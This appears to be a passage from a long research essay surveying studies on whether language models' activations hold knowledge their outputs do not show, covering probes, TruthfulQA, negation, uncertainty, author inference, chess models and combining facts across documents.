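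Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish information that never reaches the output from information that the output contains but the usual threshold discards. They also built a task in which the model judges a claim about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe ranked the claims better than the output did, at 70% against 59%. On long paths, both were close to chance.

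Other comparisons support the suspicion that much of what probes find is already available from the model's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reports that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. What remained depended on the architecture and training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error detector that already used information from the output of a Qwen and a Llama model. The detector's ranking improved by 0.2 to 6 percentage points, with the smallest gains on a task where detection from the output alone was already nearly perfect.

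### A correctness direction and the large gap on TruthfulQA

The choice of baseline also matters for one of the largest gaps between activations and output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compute a direction from 50 questions with known answers. For each question $q_i$, they take the activations $h$ at the end of the correct answer $a_i^+$, subtract the average over the $K$ incorrect answers $a_{ik}^-$, and then average these differences:

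$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(q_i,a_i^+) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(q_i,a_{ik}^-)\Big).$$

To answer a new question, they choose the option whose activations point furthest along $d$. Subtracting the activations for incorrect answers matters. When they subtracted those for an empty answer instead, the direction mostly reflected whether an answer was present, and it did worse than cloze scoring in the three smallest models.

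With the incorrect answers subtracted, the direction beat cloze scoring by 10 to 32 percentage points on a school science test in five post-trained models. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers read the output, rather than from unexpressed knowledge. The only output score they compared was cloze scoring, adjusted for length, which doesn't show the model the options side by side. In another test, the researchers used the direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer. The researchers attribute this result to the longer and more varied wording of these answers.

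The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, where Armstrong and colleagues found that cloze scoring was right on 29 to 40% of the questions and the direction was right on 72 to 81%, an improvement of 38 to 52 points. Because all five models had post-training, the result may not hold for base models.

Both the simulator view and its opponents would expect a wide gap on TruthfulQA between what a model's internal states hold and what its answers show. In an ordinary science test, the option that people most often call correct usually is correct, so predicting what people write and knowing the facts lead to the same answer. TruthfulQA uses questions that people often answer wrongly, so a network might represent the correct answer and still give the popular one a higher probability.

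The improvement on TruthfulQA could occur even if the network doesn't represent which answer is true. The researchers computed the direction for TruthfulQA from the benchmark's own questions. When they used the direction from the science test instead, TruthfulQA scores in the three smallest models rose 5 to 13 points above cloze scoring, compared with 38 to 45 points for TruthfulQA's own direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles in most models. Fifty examples may be enough to learn how TruthfulQA's correct answers differ in style, for instance that they often deny something the question assumes. Or, as the persona hypothesis would suggest, the direction may pick out the kind of writer who debunks myths.

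The gap was no smaller in the larger models. It was about 42 points in both Qwen models, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it grew from 43 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 52 in the 8-billion one. The larger Llama had a lower cloze score than the smaller one (29% against 33%), as Lin and colleagues would have expected of a better predictor. But the larger Qwen had a higher score than the smaller one (40% against 31%), so size alone doesn't determine how strongly popular errors affect the output.

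### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

The output baseline is harder to choose when a model writes freely, because there is no list of options. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether answers that models had already written were correct. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Earlier work had usually probed the last token of a response. Probing the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, improved the predictions considerably.

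In the post-trained Mistral, this probe ranked correct trivia answers above incorrect ones 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best score based on the output. In the post-trained Llama, the figures were 83% and 79%. The researchers report consistent patterns in the base models. For some questions, the probe favoured the right answer even though the model regularly wrote a wrong one.

But a probe trained on one task worked only on others that required similar skills. For example, one trained on factual questions was no better than the output's confidence at judging answers about the sentiment of a review. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several notions of truth. This agrees with the nearly perpendicular directions that Armstrong and colleagues found, and it makes it seem less likely that a single store of beliefs lies behind all the answers. A network could still store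 its facts in one place and mark correct answers differently in each kind of task.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give hidden knowledge an exact definition. Take a question with a set of correct answers $A$ and a set of plausible incorrect ones $B$, and any method $S$ of scoring answers. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs that it ranks properly:

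$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[S(a)>S(b)\big].$$

A model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its activations gives a higher $K$ than every score that uses only its output probabilities. The researchers couldn't try every output score, so they compared a probe with three of them: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The questions were about who a person's spouse was, who made a product, who wrote a book and which label released a record. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

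The example question is which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes the B58, a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a post-trained model.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (counted as correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
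| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked properly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Averaged over three post-trained models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of P(True), which was always the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

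A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap as easily as it explained the model that always answered "YES", because adding a constant to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change how the answers rank, and $K$ depends only on that ranking. A better way of asking might still reduce the gap, since P(True) gave almost the same high score to four of the six answers about the bus. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, although Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and products in its training data out of the test.

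Using the hidden knowledge improved accuracy less than one might expect from the gap in $K$. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers also added the correct answer to any set of samples that lacked it.

In some cases a probe may also supply knowledge that the network lacks. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear probes on language models' activations to estimate economic statistics, using only a few dozen labelled examples. The probes were often more accurate than the models' written answers, particularly for less common statistics. The models may have stored those statistics, but a probe could also have learned from the labels to estimate a region's unemployment from features for its location and main industries. In that case, the model would contain the evidence for the estimate without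 having made the estimate itself.

There is also reason to doubt that a network's activations show whether its answers are correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that activations must contain the model's own decision to refuse a question, whereas correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world. In the paper's tests on small models, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt, such as the category of the question.

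Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, similarly argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned. They describe one class of false answers whose activations largely overlap with those of true answers, so the usual detection methods miss them. When a base model repeats a popular myth it has read thousands of times, its answer could easily belong to this class.

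### Negated statements and the authorship of texts

Most of these gaps were found in post-trained models. The clearest evidence from base models concerns statements containing "not". In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared how six base models and their post-trained versions answered "True" or "False" to statements from Marks and Tegmark, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. Laubrock measured the log-odds of the two answers, not just which one the model preferred, so that a fixed preference for one answer would not count as ignorance.

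The measure is $d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$. AUC is how often a random true statement scores above a random false one, and $z$ converts this share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A value of 0 means the scores separate true from false statements no better than chance, and a negative value means false statements tend to score higher. The highest possible value with this number of statements is 4.54.

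| Model | Probe on base model | Answers of base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes were perfect on all six base models, but OLMo 2's answers ranked a true statement above a false one only about 71% of the time, and Apertus's about 27% of the time, well below chance. The results for the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models rarely answered with either of the two words. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 had no gap between probes and answers, so next-token prediction doesn't inevitably make a model ignore the "not".

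Laubrock found a clue to the cause when he trained another probe on the same statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked them the wrong way round. The probe was evidently detecting whether the city and the country belong together, an association like those Marks and Tegmark suspected in smaller models. The answers may have followed this association too, but Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement.

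This is latent knowledge in that the activations contain information which the answers don't state. It looks like a calculation whose result doesn't reach the answer. It is not a sign that the model is hiding its own view behind a character's, since a sentence denying that Bokaro is in China wouldn't lead an ordinary writer to think it is there. It is also unclear whether the base models use the result. When Laubrock shifted the activations at the end of the prompt along the truth direction, the answers of the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus moved towards the correct word, but those of the base models did not move reliably.

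The gap was much smaller on a set of more varied facts without negation. OLMo 2's base model scored 1.79 in its answers and 2.15 with a probe. Its answers there seem to have been limited mainly by what it knew. Gekhman and colleagues found larger gaps for facts, but they compared many possible answers to each question, including some wrong ones that the model was very prone to give.

Laubrock traced the improvement to the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example dialogues. In Apertus, a hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers still answered well, but one with the base model's first 16 layers again ranked the statements the wrong way round. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning had also changed how the network represents the statement. Copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 produced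 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same operation never produced more than 23%, and most of the change was in the part of the prompt after the statement.

In contrast, post-training made the models' answers worse when Laubrock asked whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message, newspaper article or textbook summary. A good predictor of text should pick up this difference, as it should a writer's first language. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' answers were often close to chance or below it. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across the six model families. For textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's $d'$ fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

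These probes are weaker evidence of knowledge than the probes for negated statements. A classifier that only counted words did as well or better, so the clues were in the wording of the text. The clues also differed between kinds of text. A probe that Laubrock trained on the newspaper articles ranked human chat messages as more machine-like than machine-written ones in the models where he tried it. The activations therefore contained many features that can help identify machine-written text, but apparently no general representation of whether a machine wrote it.

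The training data may explain why the two effects differ. Laubrock searched the example dialogues used for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. He then fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on ordinary dialogues plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its answers improved greatly on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, where $d'$ reached 2.18 and 1.39. On the chat messages, $d'$ fell to −0.58, because the features that identify a generated news article don't identify a generated chat message. A small amount of training can thus make a model's answers use information that the network already has, but not necessarily the right information.

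### Telling ignorance from randomness

The facts in these experiments were ones that some writer could have known. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of something no writer could have known about, a model's own ignorance. They examined the activations of open-source models from three families after each model had read a question but before it began to answer. A direction computed from trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be correct, and it also worked on other sets of factual questions. But this may not show that the models represent their own ignorance, because some questions are hard for every model, and a network could recognise that a question is about an obscure person without representing anything about itself.

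Ordinary text adds a further complication, because a model can be uncertain even when it has all the relevant knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate this with a Swedish lake. A model that splits its probability among several countries after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is missing a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and no amount of knowledge would settle which one the writer chose. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. The 0.7 and 0.3 in the mirror example were entirely aleatoric.

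Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. They collected tokens that a small model, such as LLaMA 7B, was uncertain about, and checked LLaMA 65B's predictions for them. They counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance if the large model was confident, and as randomness in the text if the large model was uncertain too. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the small model's activations alone. Both LLaMA models are base models, and the Wikipedia articles in the test were newer than their training data, so neither could have memorised them.

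The probes ranked the two kinds of token correctly more than 90% of the time. Probes trained on Wikipedia also ranked tokens from other sources, such as computer code, correctly more than 80% of the time. A small model tends to be more uncertain where a large one is, which would make the task too easy, so the researchers also trained probes on tokens for which the small model's uncertainty was nearly the same.

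This is good evidence that base models represent more about their uncertainty than their next-token probabilities show, but weaker evidence that they represent their own abilities. The tokens that counted as ignorance were often dates, names and technical terms, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the sentence calls for one definite name, which is a fact about the sentence rather than about the model's knowledge. Someone who also saw that the model's probabilities were spread out could infer that it doesn't know the name, but the network itself may not have made that inference. The labels also contain errors, because a fact that even the large model doesn't know is mislabeled as randomness.

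Ahdritz and colleagues devised another test, which needs no labels. It compares a model's predictions when the same text appears twice, because the two kinds of uncertainty affect the second prediction differently. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" and "Finland" a probability of 0.5 each, and also gives heads and tails 0.5 each for a coin toss. If the document then names Sweden and later repeats the sentence about the lake, the probability of "Sweden" should rise to nearly 1. If the document reports heads and then describes a new toss, the probability of heads should stay at 0.5.

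The researchers take the small model's three most likely next tokens and, for each one, build a prompt that contains the original text, that token, and the original text again. If the model becomes confident and repeats one of the tokens, they classify its uncertainty as ignorance. The method had some success, though less than the probes, so the difference between ignorance and other uncertainty seems to affect how base models predict text.

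Training therefore rewards a network for distinguishing a gap in its knowledge from randomness, since documents often mention a fact more than once. This is a problem for the claim that a base model contains only simulated writers, because whoever wrote the sentence about Vänern presumably knew the country, so the doubt must belong to the predictor. A defender of the simulator view can reply that, if the model is a mixture of text-producing processes, reading "Sweden" makes the processes that would write it more probable. The mixture then behaves exactly as the repetition test requires, without any separate estimate of what the model can answer. That reply seems fair, but a defender who makes it concedes that the weights contain information about the model's own uncertainty that none of the simulated writers has.

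A base model might never express such ignorance. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training. They measured its perplexity on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, and 92 that added a fictional act to a real event. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so a value of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

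The average was 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones, such as an emperor sending the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. It was highest, at 132.8, for the mixed events. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. Complete descriptions of the real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them.

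Chen and colleagues also counted expressions of doubt in the model's answers, such as "not known" or "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. They regard this difference as only suggestive, because it comes from repeated measurements during a single training run. In the classical texts, officials often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, and the model had learned to write the phrase where an official would. The researchers found a similar lack of expressed doubt in GPT-2 and in Japanese models, although the two smallest Japanese models did not distinguish real from invented history.

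Despite the paper's title, this experiment doesn't show that the activations contain anything the output lacks, because perplexity measures the model's output. High perplexity also isn't a judgment that an event never happened, since a poet who can fly would be surprising in most texts, true or false. The experiment is more informative about the words a base model uses for doubt. In its training text, these words express the writer's ignorance or politeness. Prediction alone never teaches the model to use them for its own ignorance, because no document reports what the model doesn't know. A base model could therefore represent a gap in its knowledge quite accurately and still write a confident answer. It would need further training in introspection to report the gap.

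## Whether a base model can know things that no writer knew

No writer in a network's training text could have described what that network doesn't know. Writers also leave out facts about themselves, and none of them has worked out certain facts about the world. A model could learn such things in at least three ways. It could average over many writers, so that their separate mistakes cancel. It could infer what caused a text from traces in the wording, as a reader might guess someone's home town from their slang. Or it could combine facts from documents whose writers never read each other's work. The simulator view explains some of these methods much more easily than others, so a model that surpasses its sources is evidence against that view only if we know which method it used.

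### Predicting text better than people do

Base models became better than people years ago at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on a website where they guessed each token of a web page before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. The base model GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even the smallest model tested, a base model called GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

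People aren't used to thinking in fragments of words, which may explain part of the gap. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, but this filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

Log loss depends on all the probabilities a predictor assigns, and nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second game, the researchers therefore showed 54 people two possible next tokens, one from the real page and one from GPT-2 small, another base model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Let $r(x,y)$ be how many times likelier a person finds token $x$ than the real token $y$. The person's probability for the real token is then

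$$h(y) = \Big(\sum_x r(x,y)\Big)^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if there were only three tokens and someone gave the real one 0.5 and the others 0.3 and 0.2, the ratios would be 1, 0.6 and 0.4. They add up to 2, which gives the correct probability of 0.5. The researchers estimated the full sum from the few tokens that GPT-2 small had generated. On this measure, too, people did worse than GPT-2 small, though some of them found the scoring confusing and the form allowed only eleven answers.

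Shlegeris and colleagues note that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. Predicting web pages also takes very broad knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that the result may reflect how much general knowledge models store, though each piece of it could still have come from some writer.

The players were also guessing words that other people had written. The person who wrote "I grew up in Leeds" already knew the last word, while a player had to guess it. The comparison therefore can't show that a model knows more than its writers did. It does count against the idea that a base model predicts text by working out what a typical human reader would expect, because a network that did only this would predict about as badly as the players.

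### What a text gives away about its writer

Some users of the GPT-4 base model have reported that it identified them. When Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, tried it as a writing assistant, the simulated assistant repeatedly attributed the text to him. A Haskell programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts repository that included her name. These anecdotes come without a count of how often the model named the wrong person. The drafts may also have repeated ideas that the writers had already published under their own names.

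Recognising an author can take less evidence than expected. Suppose a million people are equally likely to have written a draft, and each of its habits of phrasing is four times as likely from the real author as from anyone else. Ten independent habits multiply the real author's odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, which raises them from one to a million to roughly even. Another ten make the identification nearly certain.

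A simulator of writers needs estimates like this to predict the next word. In the formula that treats a model as a mixture of text-producing processes, these estimates are the weights $P(s\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$. A Melbourne commuter complaining about a junction has no reason to name the city but is more likely than most people to mention a tram. If Melbourne writers continue "so I took the" with "tram" 40% of the time and other writers 2% of the time, representing the writer's city lowers the model's loss on "tram" from about 3.9 to 0.9.

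The commuter is based on an example in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). Someone wrote that they always got stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* tested how well nine language models could guess personal attributes, such as age, income and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users with hand-labelled profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

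GPT-4 still identified the location about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had deleted the place names and other personal details it detected, compared with about 86% before. Staab and colleagues also checked whether models, including base versions of Llama 2, had memorised the comments. They gave the models the beginning of each long comment, compared their continuations with the real ones, and found only a few matches, mostly web addresses and well-known jokes.

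The main experiment tested a post-trained GPT-4 and scored it on agreement with what human labellers had inferred, so it can't show that the model detected anything people could not. But the labellers could use search engines for hard cases and could see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. The labellers had needed the forum's name for 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 worked out many of these without it. Base models can also use clues in text, and one guessed bloggers' gender better than human annotators did.

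As with a writer's first language, the simulator view has no difficulty with any of this, since the commuter knew where they lived.

### Estimating the skill of chess players

None of these reports shows whether a model uses its estimate of a writer to predict text. Chess records allow a direct test. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks from scratch on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks learned only to predict the next character of a game's list of moves, so they are base models for chess. The lists omitted the players' ratings.

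Karvonen trained linear probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35 of each game. The best probe on the larger, 16-layer network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights. Skill probes worked best at the last layer, while probes for the positions of the pieces were most accurate around layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that the estimate then affects which move it predicts.

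To test this, Karvonen subtracted the average activations for low-rated games from those for high-rated games and used the difference as a skill vector. The table shows how often the larger network beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish when Karvonen changed the network's activations with vectors of this kind.

| Start of the game | No change | More skill | Less skill |
|---|---|---|---|
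| Ordinary board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network evidently uses something related to skill when it predicts moves. Karvonen suggests that the effect may be large after random moves because the network estimates that the players are beginners and predicts beginners' moves. If so, the network could play much better than it did, and changing its estimate of the players' skill made it do so. Few-shot examples may have had a similar effect on Chinchilla's answers to TruthfulQA.

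These networks also learned to represent the board well from human games. The best probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, and the networks' moves changed appropriately when Karvonen removed a piece from their internal representation of the board. The Othello network that learned from championship games failed tests of coherence, perhaps because it was trained on so few, but Karvonen's probes and interventions are also less demanding than those tests.

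### Playing better than every player in the data

Karvonen's networks were weaker than the average player in their data, but other chess models have played better than every player in theirs. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained separate models on games from the same website by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. These were also base models for chess, trained only to predict the next character and not given the ratings. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

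The models surpassed their sources only when the program chose moves at a low temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a move with a probability of 0.3 comes up 30% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Choosing the most probable move is like taking a vote. Suppose a model learns from three players, each of whom blunders in a different one of three positions. In each position the other two play the right move, so the most probable move is right in all three, and the model plays better than any of the players it learned from.

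| Position | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Best move | Best move | Best move |
| 2 | Best move | Blunder | Best move | Best move |
| 3 | Best move | Best move | Blunder | Best move |

Each player finds the best move in two of the three positions. A perfect imitator of the group gives the best move a probability of two thirds in each position. If it plays moves in proportion to their probabilities, it is right two thirds of the time, as each player is. If it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move in all three positions, which none of the players did.

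Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't surpass its best source at a temperature of 1 if every source is equally likely to have produced each move. The average quality of its play, $R(\bar f)$, is then the average over its $k$ sources:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

Voting can help only if the players make different mistakes. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all blundered in position 1, the model would play that blunder too, with complete confidence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model limited to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from because the moves in its data were less varied than in the other two sets. For the model limited to 1000, most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious mistake.

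This result fits the suggestion, made by the commenter on the Chinchilla experiments, that averaged human opinion is the closest thing to latent knowledge. The averaged player is better than any real one, but each of its moves wins the vote because many real players chose it. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Anyone can also read the move that wins the vote from the model's probabilities, so it isn't hidden from the output.

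A model can be much more accurate than the writers it learned from, because it averages over their errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented facts about fictional people, places and other things, and a group of "experts" who wrote paragraphs about them. They then trained GPT-2, a base model, on these paragraphs by ordinary next-token prediction. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, with its mistakes chosen at random. Trained on 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions about the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The true answer was usually the most common one, because about 20 experts gave it for a typical fact while the other 80 were spread over many different errors.

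People often make the same mistakes, as with broken mirrors, but a model can still surpass its sources if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions from the two fields, each person is right half the time. If 80% of the text on each subject comes from the expert in it, a model that imitates them is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here because the two people aren't equally likely to write about each subject.

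Abreu and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. The model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts who kept to their own subjects, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The simulator view explains this at least as well as it explains voting, since the model can answer a legal question as a lawyer would. This is also one reason a network can know more than any one person, even if someone already knew each thing it knows.

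### Combining facts from separate documents

If nobody has read two papers together, no single writer knows the connection between them, so neither voting nor choosing the right expert will produce it. Abreu and colleagues tested this case with questions that needed two facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know which village a composer was born in, and another might know which river runs through that village. The question would be which river runs through the composer's birthplace.

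For this experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, apparently a base model, on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 examples in which one expert combined two facts. It learned almost all the single facts. On questions that combined facts from different experts, its accuracy was 34%, compared with 20% for the better of two shortcuts, such as guessing the answer that most often goes with the second part of the question. Rewording the paragraphs raised its accuracy to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the name of the village, before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%, because it then needed only to recall what the other expert had written about the village.

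Models also score low without written steps when the facts appear together in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that other people were born in the same years, and the last asks for a birth year. For example, given that Bill was born in 1948 and Dora was born in the same year as Bill, the model must give Dora's birth year immediately, without first writing down the intermediate person, Bill. Models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining did not reliably beat random guessing, which is right a third of the time. The ability only began to appear in these runs, the largest in the study, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text mostly removed it.

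If a base model can't reliably connect two sentences in its context, it will probably miss many connections between papers that appeared far apart in its training. Larger models may do better, and a base model can write out intermediate steps if the document it is continuing allows for them. Post-trained systems that reason at length have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, but this doesn't show how much next-token prediction contributes by itself.

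Training can also combine evidence without any written reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on noisy statements of their distances and directions from other cities. No single statement identified a city. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney, for instance, only places City 50337 on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third can rule one out. These other cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no nearby city could reveal the location.

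The trained models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. They could also use the city's identity to answer questions about local food, giving the right answer an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. In another experiment, models learned from individual tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Their answers showed which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have pooled evidence from many examples.

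The models did much worse when given up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them, and essentially failed for both the cities and the coins. This suggests that the trained models inferred the hidden facts during training, rather than by recalling a few examples when answering.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been post-trained before this experiment, and the experiment's training data focused on a few hidden facts. The researchers note that inferring such facts might be harder in ordinary pretraining, where the clues would be scattered among many irrelevant documents, though the variety of the data might help. The results were unreliable even under these favourable conditions, particularly for complicated rules.

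The researchers also knew the cities, since they had calculated the distances, but the inference doesn't depend on that. Similar distances could come from sailors who each recorded how far they had travelled to an island that none of them could place on a map. A model that located the island would know something that none of the sailors knew. As with the weather station, the simulator view can accept this only if its defender counts the island as part of the process that produced the sailors' logs.

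### Materials that nobody had yet tested

A much simpler system than a base model also provides evidence that scientific text contains undiscovered facts. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that represents each word in published research as a list of numbers, called a word vector. The system learns these vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear together. The vectors reflected the structure of the periodic table, although nobody had programmed any chemistry into the system.

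The researchers used the vectors to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity. They ranked materials by how closely their vectors matched the vector for "thermoelectric". If papers describe a compound's crystal structure and electrical properties in much the same words as papers on known thermoelectrics use, the compound will rank highly even when no paper has suggested using it this way. According to Tshitoyan and colleagues, their method could recommend a material for a use several years before researchers discovered that use. Jain, quoted by Berkeley Lab, said the algorithm could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

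This is a basic form of recombination, and it comes close to the unnoticed medical connection. But later discoveries are an imperfect test, because they depend on what scientists choose to study. If a compound resembles known thermoelectrics on paper, researchers may notice the resemblance too and test the compound. The vectors could then be predicting researchers' interests, which is what a simulator of writers should do. Measuring the highly ranked materials, or calculating their properties from physics, gives better evidence, because the result doesn't depend on how popular the materials are.

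The vectors provide a list of promising candidates, many of which may fail, so even a successful ranking does not amount to knowledge that a particular compound is thermoelectric. A base model learns from far richer context and could represent more of the reasons a compound might work, but it could also fail to connect the evidence, as the two-fact questions show.

The simulator view can explain recombination in two ways. The first is the commenter's fallback, that the network pools opinions by Bayesian reasoning. The second is that the model simulates someone who doesn't exist, such as a chemist who has read every paper. However, this chemist can only know what the network has worked out. To predict the chemist's opinion of an untested compound, the network itself has to connect the papers. A defender can still call this simulation, but that wouldn't show that the model has no new information.

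### Results from after the training text ends

The cleanest way to rule out copying is to train a model only on text written before a certain date and test it on what people found out afterwards, since no writer in the training data could have reported the answers. In practice, the date is hard to enforce because people edit old web pages and add notes to scanned books. A single sentence from after the cut-off could let the model recall an answer it appears to have worked out.

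A model can also make a correct forecast without knowing anything that people didn't. If 80% of the experiments in a field find that a treatment works, a model that always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. Experts who have read the same literature might do as well. The test therefore needs expert forecasts for comparison, and cases where the usual result did not occur.

Base models can take such a test without needing to follow instructions. A researcher can write two versions of a paper's abstract that differ only in the result, and check which version has the lower loss under the model. The false version should be as well written and as similar to other findings as the real one, or the model could choose correctly from those cues alone.

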